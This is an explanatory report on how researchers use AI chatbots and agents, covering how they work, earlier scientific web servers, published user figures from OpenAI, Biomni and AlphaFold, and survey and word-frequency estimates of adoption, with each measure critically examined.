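# How researchers use public AI chatbots: user numbers, adoption, and access to scientific methods for people without specialist skills

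## What a chat interface is and how it came into research

An AI chatbot is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers with text, computer code, charts or a summary of published papers. Anyone with a web browser can open one. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work similarly. Since late 2022 researchers have used chatbots to find papers, write and repair code, analyse data and draft manuscripts. Some of that work used to require programming or statistics, which many scientists never learned in depth, so chatbots affect who can do a scientific analysis as well as how fast it goes.

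### How a request becomes a result

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, an AI system that produces text or code in reply to a request. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this training to a fill-in-the-blank word game. The model guesses a missing word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that later guesses are closer. According to its release post (OpenAI, 2022), ChatGPT went through a further stage in which human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to steer the model towards answers like the higher-ranked ones.

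A chat interface is a window where a user types messages, called prompts, and the system replies to each one. Earlier prompts and replies stay part of the input, so a follow-up can be as short as "now leave out the females".

Suppose a biologist has a spreadsheet of measurements from forty mice, half of which received a drug, and asks a chatbot whether the two groups differ. The chatbot's response depends on what its developers have connected to the model.

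Without connected tools, the model can only write text. It can explain which statistical test suits two groups, or supply a script for a biologist to run elsewhere. If the biologist pastes the numbers into the window, it may also offer an average, but it produces this by predicting digits. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), a Meta paper about a language model for science, cites earlier work in which a model's accuracy at multiplication tracked how often the terms appeared in its training text, and suggests handing calculations to ordinary programs. Models calculate far better now than they did in 2022, but a script is still safer because a second person can read it and run it again.

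Code execution provides that route. The biologist uploads the file, the model writes a short program, the system runs it, and the reply gives the output. *ChatMDV* (Kiourlappou, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in detail for a chat window added to MDV, a program for exploring large biological datasets. One of its example prompts, "Compare inflammation severity scores across patients filtered by disease and remission status", is close to the question about the mice. A first component rewrites the request using the conversation so far, opens the dataset, finds the exact names of the columns it needs and suggests a type of chart. The system then searches a library of code templates for the five that most resemble the request. A language model uses these results to write a Python script, the server runs it, and the user gets an interactive chart with the code and an explanation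 of why that chart was chosen. By the developers' own measure, the output matched the request in 79% to 97% of cases across three datasets. At the lower end, about one request in five goes wrong, and a user who cannot read Python has to notice the error from the chart and the explanation.

If the biologist asks whether other laboratories have seen the same effect, a model with no access to papers can answer only from what it retained in training. Taylor and colleagues conceded that this storage is unreliable because a model may blend separate pieces of information, an error researchers call hallucination. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a database or the web and adds the text it finds to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. The US data centre of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, gave the same reason for opening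 its search tools to AI systems. RCSB PDB's *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026) warned that a model relying on memory can supply "outdated, incomplete, or fabricated details" about a structure.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, running code and using other software. Given the spreadsheet, an agent might find two rows with missing values, delete them, run a test, look up comparable studies and write a paragraph with a figure. Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, works this way. This saves the biologist a good deal of time, but they may never learn that the agent deleted the two rows.

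### Code, web forms and plain language

A biologist who can program would compare the mice with a few lines of Python or R. The script is exact and will run on forty mice or forty thousand. But Kiourlappou and colleagues point out that command-line tools have a steep learning curve and that a small syntax error can make a command fail, which puts non-programmers off.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server lets researchers run AlphaFold 3 through a web form, without writing code. AlphaFold 3 is a specialised model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), describes a short procedure in which the user pastes in the protein's sequence as a string of letters, checks a preview and submits the job. A prediction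 for a thousand amino acids usually takes three to six minutes, and fewer than one job in a thousand fails. The predicted structure is coloured by confidence score to distinguish reliable parts from unreliable ones.

The form is free and needs no installation. However, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server*, a user can run only 30 jobs a day, can add only small molecules from a fixed list, and may use the service only for non-commercial work. The form also handles only one kind of question, so the biologist with the mice could not use it to analyze the spreadsheet.

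A chat interface can take questions about the spreadsheet, the protein and almost anything else, but a request in ordinary language leaves most of the method unspecified. The biologist did not say which test to run, whether to keep an extreme value, or whether the same animals appear twice. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its models usually guessed what a user meant when they should have asked, and that rewording a question could change the answer. Newer models ask more often, but two biologists with the same data can still end up with different tests if they phrase their requests differently.

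| | Writing code | Web form (AlphaFold Server) | Chat with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A script | A sequence and a few menu choices | A question and, often, a file |
| What the user must already know | A programming language and the method | What the input stands for | How to describe the problem |
| Range of questions | Whatever the user can program | One kind of prediction | Very wide |
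| Who chooses the method | The user | The developers, in advance | Largely the model, for each request |
| Help in judging the result | The user's own knowledge | Confidence scores for each prediction | The model's explanation, and the code for those who can read it |

The last row matters most for people without specialist skills. Access to a scientific method can mean permission to use a tool, the ability to get a result from it, or the ability to judge that result. AlphaFold Server provides all three to some extent, since its confidence scores show users which parts of a prediction are weak. A chatbot makes it far easier to get many kinds of results. But when it reports that the drug had a significant effect, the biologist has no comparable score for judging whether the test was the right one.

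### Web servers before 2022

Scientists who did not program had help long before chatbots. In August 1993 Amos Bairoch and Ron Appel launched ExPASy, a site with protein databases and tools. According to the obituary *Amos Bairoch (1957–2025)*, it was the first web server in molecular biology and one of the first 150 websites. SWISS-MODEL, which predicts a protein's shape from the known shapes of related proteins, appeared at about the same time. Biasini, Bienert and colleagues (2014) reported in *SWISS-MODEL* that non-specialists could use it from a browser. By then it was handling more than 900,000 requests a year.

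Galaxy, which began in 2005, went further than a single form. Biologists with no programming experience can run one analysis tool after another through the same web pages, and it stores a complete history of the steps, as its developers explained in *The Galaxy platform for accessible, reproducible and collaborative biomedical analyses* (2016). Hand-written code does not automatically supply this history, or provenance record. *Guidance framework to apply best practices in ecological data analysis*, a later comparison by ecologists, notes that someone working in code must keep track of settings at each run, whereas Galaxy logs them.

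The journal *Nucleic Acids Research* has published an annual issue on web servers since 2003. *The 20th annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue 2022* (Seelow, 2022) reports 301 proposals and 102 accepted papers for the July 2022 issue. So shortly before ChatGPT's release, the life sciences already had many free tools for people who avoided the command line, but no single place to ask any question. Researchers had to know that the right server existed and put their data into the format it required.

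### November 2022

Taylor and colleagues at Meta wanted their language model, Galactica, to be a single place to find scientific knowledge, replacing the search engine. They trained it on 106 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of mostly scientific material, including 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes. They left out retrieval to test how well a model could do using only its weights, although they expected that large models would probably still need retrieval for fine-grained facts.

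Meta opened a public demonstration of its model on 15 November 2022, advertising that it could summarise literature, solve mathematical problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. Users soon posted fluent nonsense it had produced, including an article about bears living in space. Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November. Its notice that day gave no reason, but thanked people for their feedback, and Meta kept the models available to researchers (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022).

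A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it" (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). She said the public had mistaken a research project for a product, and admitted that Meta had released it without a guide to responsible use. She also maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. That may be right, but it would not have helped much, because Meta had presented the model as a source of scientific knowledge and every invented fact counted against that purpose.

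OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Galactica closed. Like Galactica, it could give plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense, and OpenAI listed this first among the limitations in its release post. But the company offered ChatGPT as a general assistant and a free "research preview", and asked users to report its failures. The dialogue format also helped, because users could object to a poor answer or ask again.

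Researchers began using ChatGPT because it could help with many kinds of tasks, although it was not designed for science. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, contrast it with earlier AI in research, which developers typically built for one task, such as classifying medical images or predicting protein structures. A language model can help researchers search the literature, develop hypotheses, write code and draft manuscripts, all in the same chat window.

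### From chat window to workbench

The first version of ChatGPT could give a biologist advice on how to compare two groups of mice, but it could not open the spreadsheet with the data. Over the next few years OpenAI and its competitors added web search, file upload and code execution, and chatbots began to do analyses as well as advise on them. In 2025 and 2026 the companies began to target researchers directly. Anthropic built Claude Science, a workbench for scientists. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* describes plugins that link ChatGPT to scientific databases and computational notebooks, a life-science model called GPT-Rosalind for "qualified research organizations", and free access to ChatGPT Pro for academic researchers. These are the seller's own descriptions and are not evidence of how well the tools work in a laboratory.

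People who run scientific web servers have been less enthusiastic about chat interfaces. *The 23rd annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue 2025* (2025) reports that several groups proposed chat-based servers for that issue and that the journal accepted none of them. Some gave no better answers than a general-purpose chatbot, some lacked documentation, and others failed review, often because of unreliable output. In *The 24th annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue (2026)*, Seelow (2026) acknowledged that typing a question may be easier than using a web form, but found the results "often disappointing". He would still go to an official website for a drug's contraindications. He was judging chatbots that research groups had submitted to one journal, a narrower group than the leading commercial systems.

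Seelow thought that models that query outside data sources in real time might be a way forward, and some servers are moving in that direction. *MCPmed*, a proposal from February 2026, would have each bioinformatics server keep its web page for people, add an interface for programs, and add a layer on top for AI agents. The Protein Data Bank released an agent layer of this kind in October. With such connections, biologists have less need to choose between code, forms and chat, because they can ask in plain language and an agent writes the code and calls the server.

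Before chatbots, the biologist might have taken the spreadsheet to a colleague who knew statistics. To look for signs that such arrangements are changing, Bianchini and Coroama examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each research task than the earlier trend would have predicted, and the change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before. The study uses the release date as a marker and does not observe which authors used a model, so the change may have other causes. Whether chatbots are taking the colleague's place depends on how many researchers use them, which tasks they hand over, and what happens when users lack the skills those tasks used to need, such as the colleague's ability to tell whether a test was wrong.

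## What the published user numbers measure

The companies and universities that run AI research tools publish usage figures in weekly users, cumulative users, laboratories, seats, messages or tasks. The same person can count very differently depending on the unit.

Suppose the biologist with the forty mice opens a chatbot account in March, sends twelve messages about the spreadsheet in one afternoon and never returns. A weekly user is an account active at least once in a given week, so the biologist counts only in that week's figure. A cumulative figure covers everyone who has used the tool since it opened, so the biologist stays in it permanently. An operator that counts laboratories may add the whole lab because of that afternoon. The message count rises by twelve, and the task count (some operators call tasks workflows) rises by one if the operator treats the conversation as a single job.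 A seat is a licence for one person to use a paid tool. If the university had bought one for the biologist, it would stay in the seat count all year, whether or not the biologist used it.

The number of accounts also differs from the number of people. A researcher with a private account and a university account may count as two users, and a lab that shares one login may count as one.

### OpenAI's 1.3 million

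OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) reports that about 1.3 million weekly users send ChatGPT almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics. The company based these figures on a random sample of anonymised conversations from January to December 2025. Weekly messages on these topics rose 47% over that year, from 5.7 million.

The messages average about 6.5 per user per week, a little more than one per working day. Someone repairing a script can send that many in half an hour. OpenAI does not report how the messages are distributed, so the average could describe 1.3 million people who each ask a few questions, or a minority who work with ChatGPT all day and a majority who ask one question. The 8.4 million messages also do not seem to include everything these users send. OpenAI reports that advanced users average nine prompts a week asking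 for an overview of some subject, which is more than 6.5. Either many of those prompts fell outside the advanced category or OpenAI averaged over a different group.

OpenAI counted a prompt as "advanced" if it was oriented toward research and if answering it competently took graduate-level or research-level expertise. The label therefore gives little information about the person who typed the prompt. A master's student's question about a hard problem in quantum mechanics could qualify, and so could a question from an engineer simulating a turbine blade for a manufacturer. A chemistry professor's request to shorten an email does not. OpenAI lists students and engineers among the people doing this advanced work, alongside researchers and faculty.

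The category also covers only the hard sciences and mathematics, so a sociologist running a regression may not be counted. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* lists the topics as mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, and says the largest field in the sample was computer science, data science and AI. Researchers in that field are especially hard to distinguish from software developers, since both ask how to train a neural network.

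Sorting errors could greatly distort this figure because the advanced group is such a small share of ChatGPT's users. In the same publication, OpenAI put the total at more than 800 million people, which makes the advanced group about one user in 600. If one ordinary user in a thousand were wrongly placed in that group, it would gain about 800,000 people, more than half of the reported figure. Errors in the other direction would leave real researchers out of the count. OpenAI published no error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how large either effect is.

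OpenAI cites a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the global population identifies as scientists, which comes to roughly eight million people. If all 1.3 million users were researchers, they would make up 16% of that total. If half were students and engineers in industry, the share would be 8%. The total is also uncertain, because a figure rounded to 0.1% could stand for anything from four to twelve million people. Even if all 1.3 million were researchers, their share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

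The use of chatbots in research could be higher than 16%, because the count leaves out researchers who used ChatGPT that week only for letters and administration, and everyone who used Claude or Gemini instead. Surveys measure adoption better because they ask a defined group of researchers what they do.

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, published on 29 July 2026, gives the same figures as in January, roughly 1.3 million users and about 8.4 million weekly messages, but calls the 1.3 million "people" instead of "weekly users". If messages had kept growing at the 2025 rate, the weekly total would have passed ten million by then. OpenAI most likely reprinted the January figures, although it had more recent data, since the same announcement includes charts of researchers' requests between 21 June and 20 July.

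ChatGPT's total weekly users had since grown to about 1.2 billion by the autumn, according to *OpenAI*, a report in the Polish media magazine *Press*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer count of its advanced science users by early December 2026. The 1.3 million figure therefore describes the start of the year and is best quoted with that date.

### Biomni's scientists, workflows and labs

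Stanford researchers built the biomedical agent Biomni. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), more than 15,000 scientists asked it to automate 100,000 workflows in its first nine months as an open-source project. That is an average of about seven workflows per scientist, or less than one a month.

Seven workflows in nine months can't be compared with 6.5 messages a week, because a workflow can be a large piece of work or a first attempt that the user abandoned. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* describes a user who uploaded more than 450 files from glucose monitors and activity records with a one-line request, which the agent worked on for 40 minutes. Stanford HAI counts what scientists asked Biomni to do, but does not report how many of the results anyone used.

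The same average could also come from a small group of regular users who ran most of the workflows. If 1,500 of the 15,000 scientists had run 50 workflows each, they would account for 75,000 of the total, and the other 13,500 would have run fewer than two each. The published totals are equally consistent with this pattern and with 15,000 people who each came back every six weeks.

Biomni's developers and Stanford have also counted institutions. Phylo (2026), the start-up that Biomni's creators founded, announced in February that tens of thousands of scientists had adopted the agent across more than 7,000 "research labs, biopharma companies, and healthcare organizations". By July, Stanford University was reporting that the prototype was "in use by more than 10,000 labs" in academia and industry. The increase may be real, but the two figures use different units. Phylo counted a drug company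 with hundreds of scientists the same as a university group of three, whereas Stanford called every group a lab. Neither explains how it assigned users to labs, or whether a lab counted if one person had tried the agent once.

Phylo also wrote in its announcement that early testers of its newer product, Biomni Lab, were using it every day and sending thousands of queries a month. If both statements are literally true, the group was small. For example, 300 people sending one query a day would send 9,000 a month, and fewer people would reach that total if each sent more. A few hundred daily users would be a respectable start for a specialised tool, and would give a laboratory better evidence of whether the tool is worth learning than a count of 10,000 labs with no stated level of use.

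### The AlphaFold database

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database is separate from the AlphaFold Server described earlier. Visitors use it to look up structures that AlphaFold has already predicted, and it holds more than 200 million of them.

Google DeepMind states on its AlphaFold page that over two million researchers in more than 190 countries are using the database. Further down, it says the database has "over three million users" from more than 190 countries. It does not explain the difference. One figure may be older, or DeepMind may count about a third of the users as non-researchers.

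UNESCO estimates that there are eight million researchers worldwide. Two million users would be a quarter of them, and three million more than a third, although only some branches of science deal with proteins. It is hard to believe that so many working scientists currently use one database of protein shapes. The three million is a running total ("so far"), so it probably includes students, teachers, people who looked up one protein years ago, and scientists who visited from more than one computer. It would also count a researcher who opened the database once for a lecture slide, though few people would say that researcher "uses" it.

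The same page credits the database with saving hundreds of millions of years of research. DeepMind notes that working out one structure in the laboratory can take several years, and the total looks like that time multiplied by the 200 million structures. If so, the total includes time for structures that scientists would not have tried to solve, since no laboratory was working on most of those proteins.

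### Places in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

OpenAI has also published the number of places in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, its programme of free accounts for scientists. At the launch on 29 July 2026, the company promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, with 10,000 of them to start that summer. Each successful applicant could invite up to four collaborators, who counted towards the total, so the 100,000 places might go to as few as 20,000 applicants and the people they chose. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) described a place as a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month Pro plan.

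Demand soon exceeded the first intake. By 10 August OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a University of Oklahoma letter to staff, describes these as representing up to 65,000 seats. That figure is the number of applications multiplied by five, which assumes that every applicant would fill all four guest places. OpenAI stopped taking applications directly, put newcomers on a waiting list and allocated the first 10,000 seats by lottery.

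In November OpenAI doubled its target, offering free access to up to 200,000 researchers, beginning with 50,000 new grants (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). By then 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI had therefore filled a tenth of the places. Even if every new grant holder brings the maximum number of collaborators, the next round will add 150,000 people, for a total of 170,000.

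Even these plain numbers change as others repeat them. OpenAI offered free access to "up to" 200,000 researchers. Within a day, an article about the expansion from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？* ("What do scientists use AI for?", 2026), reported the offer as covering more than 200,000.

The terms changed between the two rounds, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a help page, sets out the current ones.

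| | Pilot, from July 2026 | Round opened on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in eligible scientific fields | Research faculty and postdoctoral researchers in seven fields |
| Evidence of research | A paper on one of three preprint servers within three years | Published research in an eligible field within three years |
| Places per grant | The applicant and up to four others from the same institution | The applicant and up to two others from any academic institution |
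| Plan | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan with lower limits |
| Selection | Lottery for the first 10,000 seats | First come, first served |
| Length | 12 months | Up to 12 months |

Preprint servers are sites where researchers post papers before peer review. The seven fields are mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science, biology, chemistry (including materials research), and Earth and planetary science. Social scientists, historians, people in companies and independent researchers cannot apply. Students could join the pilot only if an eligible researcher invited them. The institution must also qualify, which for the pilot meant being a degree-granting college or university with a high level of research activity. The University of Oklahoma also told its staff to keep protected health information out of the workspace, which further limits clinical researchers.

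The programme's main effect on access is to remove the price for people who already have a university post and a recent publication. A biologist who cannot program can qualify, but the programme excludes anyone without a university post, even if they can program and have a good question.

The number of seats does not measure how much their holders use them. OpenAI moved new grants from Pro to Plus because most pilot participants would have stayed within the Plus limits, and the change let it reach more teams. Still, some evidence from the pilot points to heavy use. 智东西 reported that OpenAI's economists studied 1,819 participants who had sent more than 580,000 research messages, or about 320 each. The pilot was less than sixteen weeks old when the study came out. If all those messages date from the pilot, the participants sent at least 20 a week on average, three times the rate among the 1.3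 million. The total includes messages to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The participants had also applied for their accounts and had generous limits, so their average is a fair guide to how much committed users send, but not researchers in general.

### Questions to ask of a user number

The organisation that runs each tool, or one closely tied to it, produced all the figures above from records that outsiders cannot inspect. Press reports add little independent evidence. Axios's reports on the January figures and the July programme were both exclusives supplied by OpenAI. With the January story, it disclosed that OpenAI has a licensing agreement with Axios and helps pay for its expansion into four cities.

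The published figures cover different periods. The 1.3 million covers a week, the 15,000 covers nine months, and the three million covers the life of a database. Converting one kind of figure into another requires knowing how often people return. The date of the count also matters, as the figures OpenAI reprinted in July show.

A careful count of users states the minimum a person must do to be included. In one part of its pilot study, OpenAI counted scientists as using its tools to develop research ideas only if they had sent at least three messages of that kind during the study period. Its January publication gives no such minimum for its count of 1.3 million.

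Stanford HAI does not report how many of Biomni's 15,000 scientists ran a second workflow. Judging by logs from Asta, another AI research assistant, few people seem to return to such tools. For someone deciding whether to learn a tool, the share of new users still using it three months later would be more useful than any of the totals.

The companies that publish these counts can benefit from large numbers. Phylo announced its 7,000 organisations in the same post as $13.5 million from investors. OpenAI's January publication ends with requests to the US government, including a national scheme to give researchers broad access to advanced AI systems, which OpenAI sells. The free accounts may bring in paying customers, since a lab that has built its work around ChatGPT will have to pay for it when the grant ends, unless OpenAI renews the grant. OpenAI also reserves the right to study how participants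 use the accounts. None of this makes the counts false, but it gives the companies little reason to add definitions that would lower them.

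## How many researchers have adopted chatbots

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about four in five researchers said they had used AI tools at least once. About three in five had used them for research or other work by the summer of 2025. Regular use of agents was much rarer, at one in five among quantitative social scientists in early 2026.

An adoption rate is the share of a defined group that uses a tool. The people who run a survey cannot control which of the people they ask will reply, and small differences in the question can change the rate by 20 percentage points or more.

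### Ever, weekly and daily use

In *LLMs as Research Tools*, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 authors of published papers between November 2023 and April 2024 and found that 81% had used a large language model somewhere in their research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 answered yes to the question "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?"

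The two figures match, but the way researchers used the models had changed a lot between the surveys. In the earlier survey, 69% of respondents never used a model to clean or analyse data. In the later one, writing code to analyse data was the most common use, and Anthropic's figures imply that about two-thirds of all respondents had done it. The samples differ, but 40% of the earlier one were computer scientists, who would be expected to hand over data work sooner than sociologists. Asking researchers whether they have ever used a chatbot doesn't reveal this kind of change, because someone who asked ChatGPT for a synonym in 2023 gives the same answer as someone who runs every analysis through it.

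The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management surveyed 322 of its members in April and May 2026. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for their research or policy work in the previous twelve months. Almost two in three used one every week, and a third used one every day. If researchers worldwide used chatbots at the same weekly rate, more than five million would do so each week. That is four times OpenAI's count of advanced science users, which covers a narrower group.

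The largest survey of a single well-defined group comes from Germany. In June 2024 the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large research organisations, invited all their employees to take an anonymous survey, and 6,215 researchers completed it. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) reports that 25.9% used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them for work. The questions covered AI tools in general, so a researcher who used only an image classifier could count as a user.

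The institute's summary also gives 44.0% as the share who had used AI tools "a few times or more". That cannot be total use, because 22.2% never use the tools, which leaves about 78% who do. The 44.0% is probably from a question about familiarity, as the share one level below the 42.4% who called themselves very or fairly familiar. Digital Watch's news digest *Most German researchers now use AI* rounded total use to 80%. A reader could therefore see adoption in the same survey reported as 26%, 44% or 80%.

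Researchers who use chatbots often may still spend little time on them. *How researchers use AI*, a page from Austria's agriculture ministry (BMLUK), describes an April 2025 survey of 58 people, most of them leaders of ministry research projects. More than 80% used ChatGPT, but the median respondent spent only about an hour a week using AI for research. The sample is tiny and the figure has probably risen since, but few of the larger surveys measure hours.

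### Use for research and use for anything

The best-known surveys are by the academic publisher Wiley. In March and April 2024, 45% of 1,043 respondents used AI tools in their research, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. In August 2025, Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers and found that 84% had adopted AI, as it announced in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025).

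The share of researchers using AI tools for any purpose rose by 27 points in under a year and a half, from 57% in 2024 to 84%. Use for research and publication tasks rose by 17 points, from 45% to 62%. The headline figures of 45% and 84% are not comparable, because the first covers only research and publication tasks and the second covers any use, so the 39-point gap between them overstates the increase.

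Elsevier, a rival publisher, got similar results at almost the same time. Of the 3,234 respondents to its *Researcher of the Future* survey in August and September 2025, 84% had used AI tools and 58% had used them for work. In both publishers' surveys, about a quarter of respondents used AI only outside their work or research. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), a study of scientists who program, cites a nationally representative survey in which 65% of academic scientists used AI tools in their research at least some of the time. That survey included few junior researchers, who tend to use AI more. The three surveys put use for research or work at around 60% or a little higher in this period.

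Adoption figures also depend on which tools a survey asks about. In 2024, 31% of more than 2,200 researchers told Elsevier that they had used ChatGPT for work. In an Oxford University Press survey of similar size, 76% said they used some form of AI tool in their research. Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reported both results, and noted that machine translation was among the most popular tools in the Oxford survey. Many researchers had used machine translation for years before chatbots became available.

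By 2025, survey questions about "AI tools" mostly measured chatbot use. Wiley found that 80% of researchers used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 25% who used AI research assistants, and that on average only 11% had heard of the specialised tools it listed.

### Agents

Anthropic asked its social scientists whether they regularly (more than once a week) used an AI coding assistant "integrated into your command line". Only 20% did, and 86% of those used Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

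Comparing 81% with 20% exaggerates the gap between chatbot and agent use, because the first figure includes anyone who has ever used a model and the second includes only those who use agents more than once a week. The figures for the policy researchers are more comparable, with 84% having used a general assistant and 29% having used AI coding tools. That gap is still large, but the ratio is about three to one instead of four to one.

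Anthropic also left out people who run agents only through a desktop application. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and gets back a finished analysis may be using an agent without knowing the term. The 20% is best read as the share of quantitative social scientists who had deliberately set up a programmer's tool by early 2026. It has probably risen since, as AI companies have moved agents into ordinary applications.

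| Survey | Respondents | Any use | Regular use | Coding tools or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, Nov 2023 to Apr 2024 | 816 published authors | 81%, in research | | |
| Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, June 2024 | 6,215 researchers in Germany | 78%, for work | 26% daily | |
| Wiley, Aug 2025 | 2,430 researchers | 84% for anything, 62% for research and publication | | |
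| *Researcher of the Future*, Aug to Sept 2025 | 3,234 researchers | 84% for anything, 58% for work | | |
| Anthropic, Feb to Mar 2026 | 1,260 quantitative social scientists | 81%, in research | | 20%, more than once a week |
| PolicyViz, Apr to May 2026 | 322 public policy researchers | 84%, in the past year | Nearly two-thirds weekly, a third daily | 29% |

### Who answers the surveys

Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors. About 1.6% clicked the survey link, and after removing incomplete and hasty responses the team analysed 816, less than 1% of those contacted. With so few replies, a modest difference in willingness to answer can greatly change the result. If half of the people contacted had used a language model and those users were four times as likely to reply, 80% of the replies would come from users.

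Anthropic recruited its respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts. A recruitment notice from MIT, apparently for the same study, promised half of the participants two months of Claude Code. Anthropic expects its respondents to use and like AI more than the people who ignored the email. It found them fairly similar to an earlier group that had received a more general invitation, which is somewhat reassuring, but that group had also volunteered. The offer may also have discouraged some of the heaviest users, who already had a subscription and so had less to gain. Wiley thanked its 2024 respondents with donations to a tree-planting charity, which gave AI enthusiasts no special reason to take part.

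Publishers also mainly reach researchers who write papers. Nearly all of Wiley's 2024 respondents had submitted an article or planned to do so soon, as Chemistry World noted. People who write papers have more use for a chatbot that edits prose than laboratory technicians or industrial chemists who never publish do. The Max Planck and Fraunhofer survey has the strongest sample, because every employee received an invitation and the respondents broadly represent the two organisations. But it dates from June 2024, and chatbot use may have changed a lot in the two and a half years since.

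Embarrassment, by contrast, can lower the reported rates. In a *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers, summarised in Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing*, some respondents likened using AI in scholarly writing to cheating. Researchers who expect colleagues to share that view may not admit to using AI, even in a questionnaire.

### Estimating use from the wording of papers

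Published papers provide evidence of chatbot use that does not depend on who answers a survey. Language models favour certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", which became much more common in papers after ChatGPT's release. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found forms of "underscore" in about 20% of 2024 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, up from 3.6% in 2022.

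In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used such increases to estimate an adoption rate for 1.19 million papers from the same archive. They started with 379 marker words that had become unusually common in 2024. For each word, they measured the share of papers containing it from 2018 to 2022, fitted a straight line and extended it to 2025 to estimate the share expected if language models did not exist.

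Their example is the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, and the line predicted 33%. Out of every 100 abstracts, then, 17 contained the word only because of a language model. Those 17 must come from the 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Even if a model put "these" into every abstract it touched, it must have touched at least 17 of those 67, or 25%. In symbols, with *q* for the observed share, *p* for the expected share and *β* for the share of papers written with a model's help:

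*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Most models do not add "these" every time, so 25% is a minimum and the true share could be much higher. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set. A long text that has passed through a model will almost certainly include one of these words, so the new minimum should be close to the true share. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded those that gave unstable results and kept the highest remaining estimate. In simulated data, where they knew the true share, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of it.

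By this method, 52% of biomedical papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 showed signs of a language model, with an estimate of 89% for December 2025. Earlier studies had estimated 12% to 16% for 2024 by subtracting expected word shares from observed ones, which Holzwarth and colleagues showed to be far too low. Other teams had asked a model to write sample abstracts and then looked for its vocabulary in real ones. Two of them studied the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%, because the result depends on the model and instructions used.

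The 89% is a share of papers, so the share of researchers who use chatbots could be lower. A paper counts even if only one author used a chatbot to polish one section. If each of five authors had a 35% chance of running some of the text through a chatbot, 88% of their papers would show traces of it. Holzwarth and colleagues see their figure as consistent with a later Wiley report in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for writing assistance in mid-2025. Wiley's announcement gave 62% for research and publication tasks together, so the 70% may be a share of AI users only.

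The method also depends on extending a straight line, which becomes less reliable with each further year. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which would raise the estimate even if they didn't use a chatbot to write. Others now avoid words like "delve", which lowers it. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct editing with chatbots, but nobody has measured them well.

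The calculation also assumes that chatbot users would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. That is doubtful, because the same study found the heaviest chatbot use in countries whose authors rarely used the marker words before 2023. If chatbot users would otherwise have written "these" in only 20 of every 100 abstracts, the minimum in the example falls from 25% to 21%. The error shrinks as the share of users approaches 100%, so it affects the 89% estimate less than estimates in the middle of the range.

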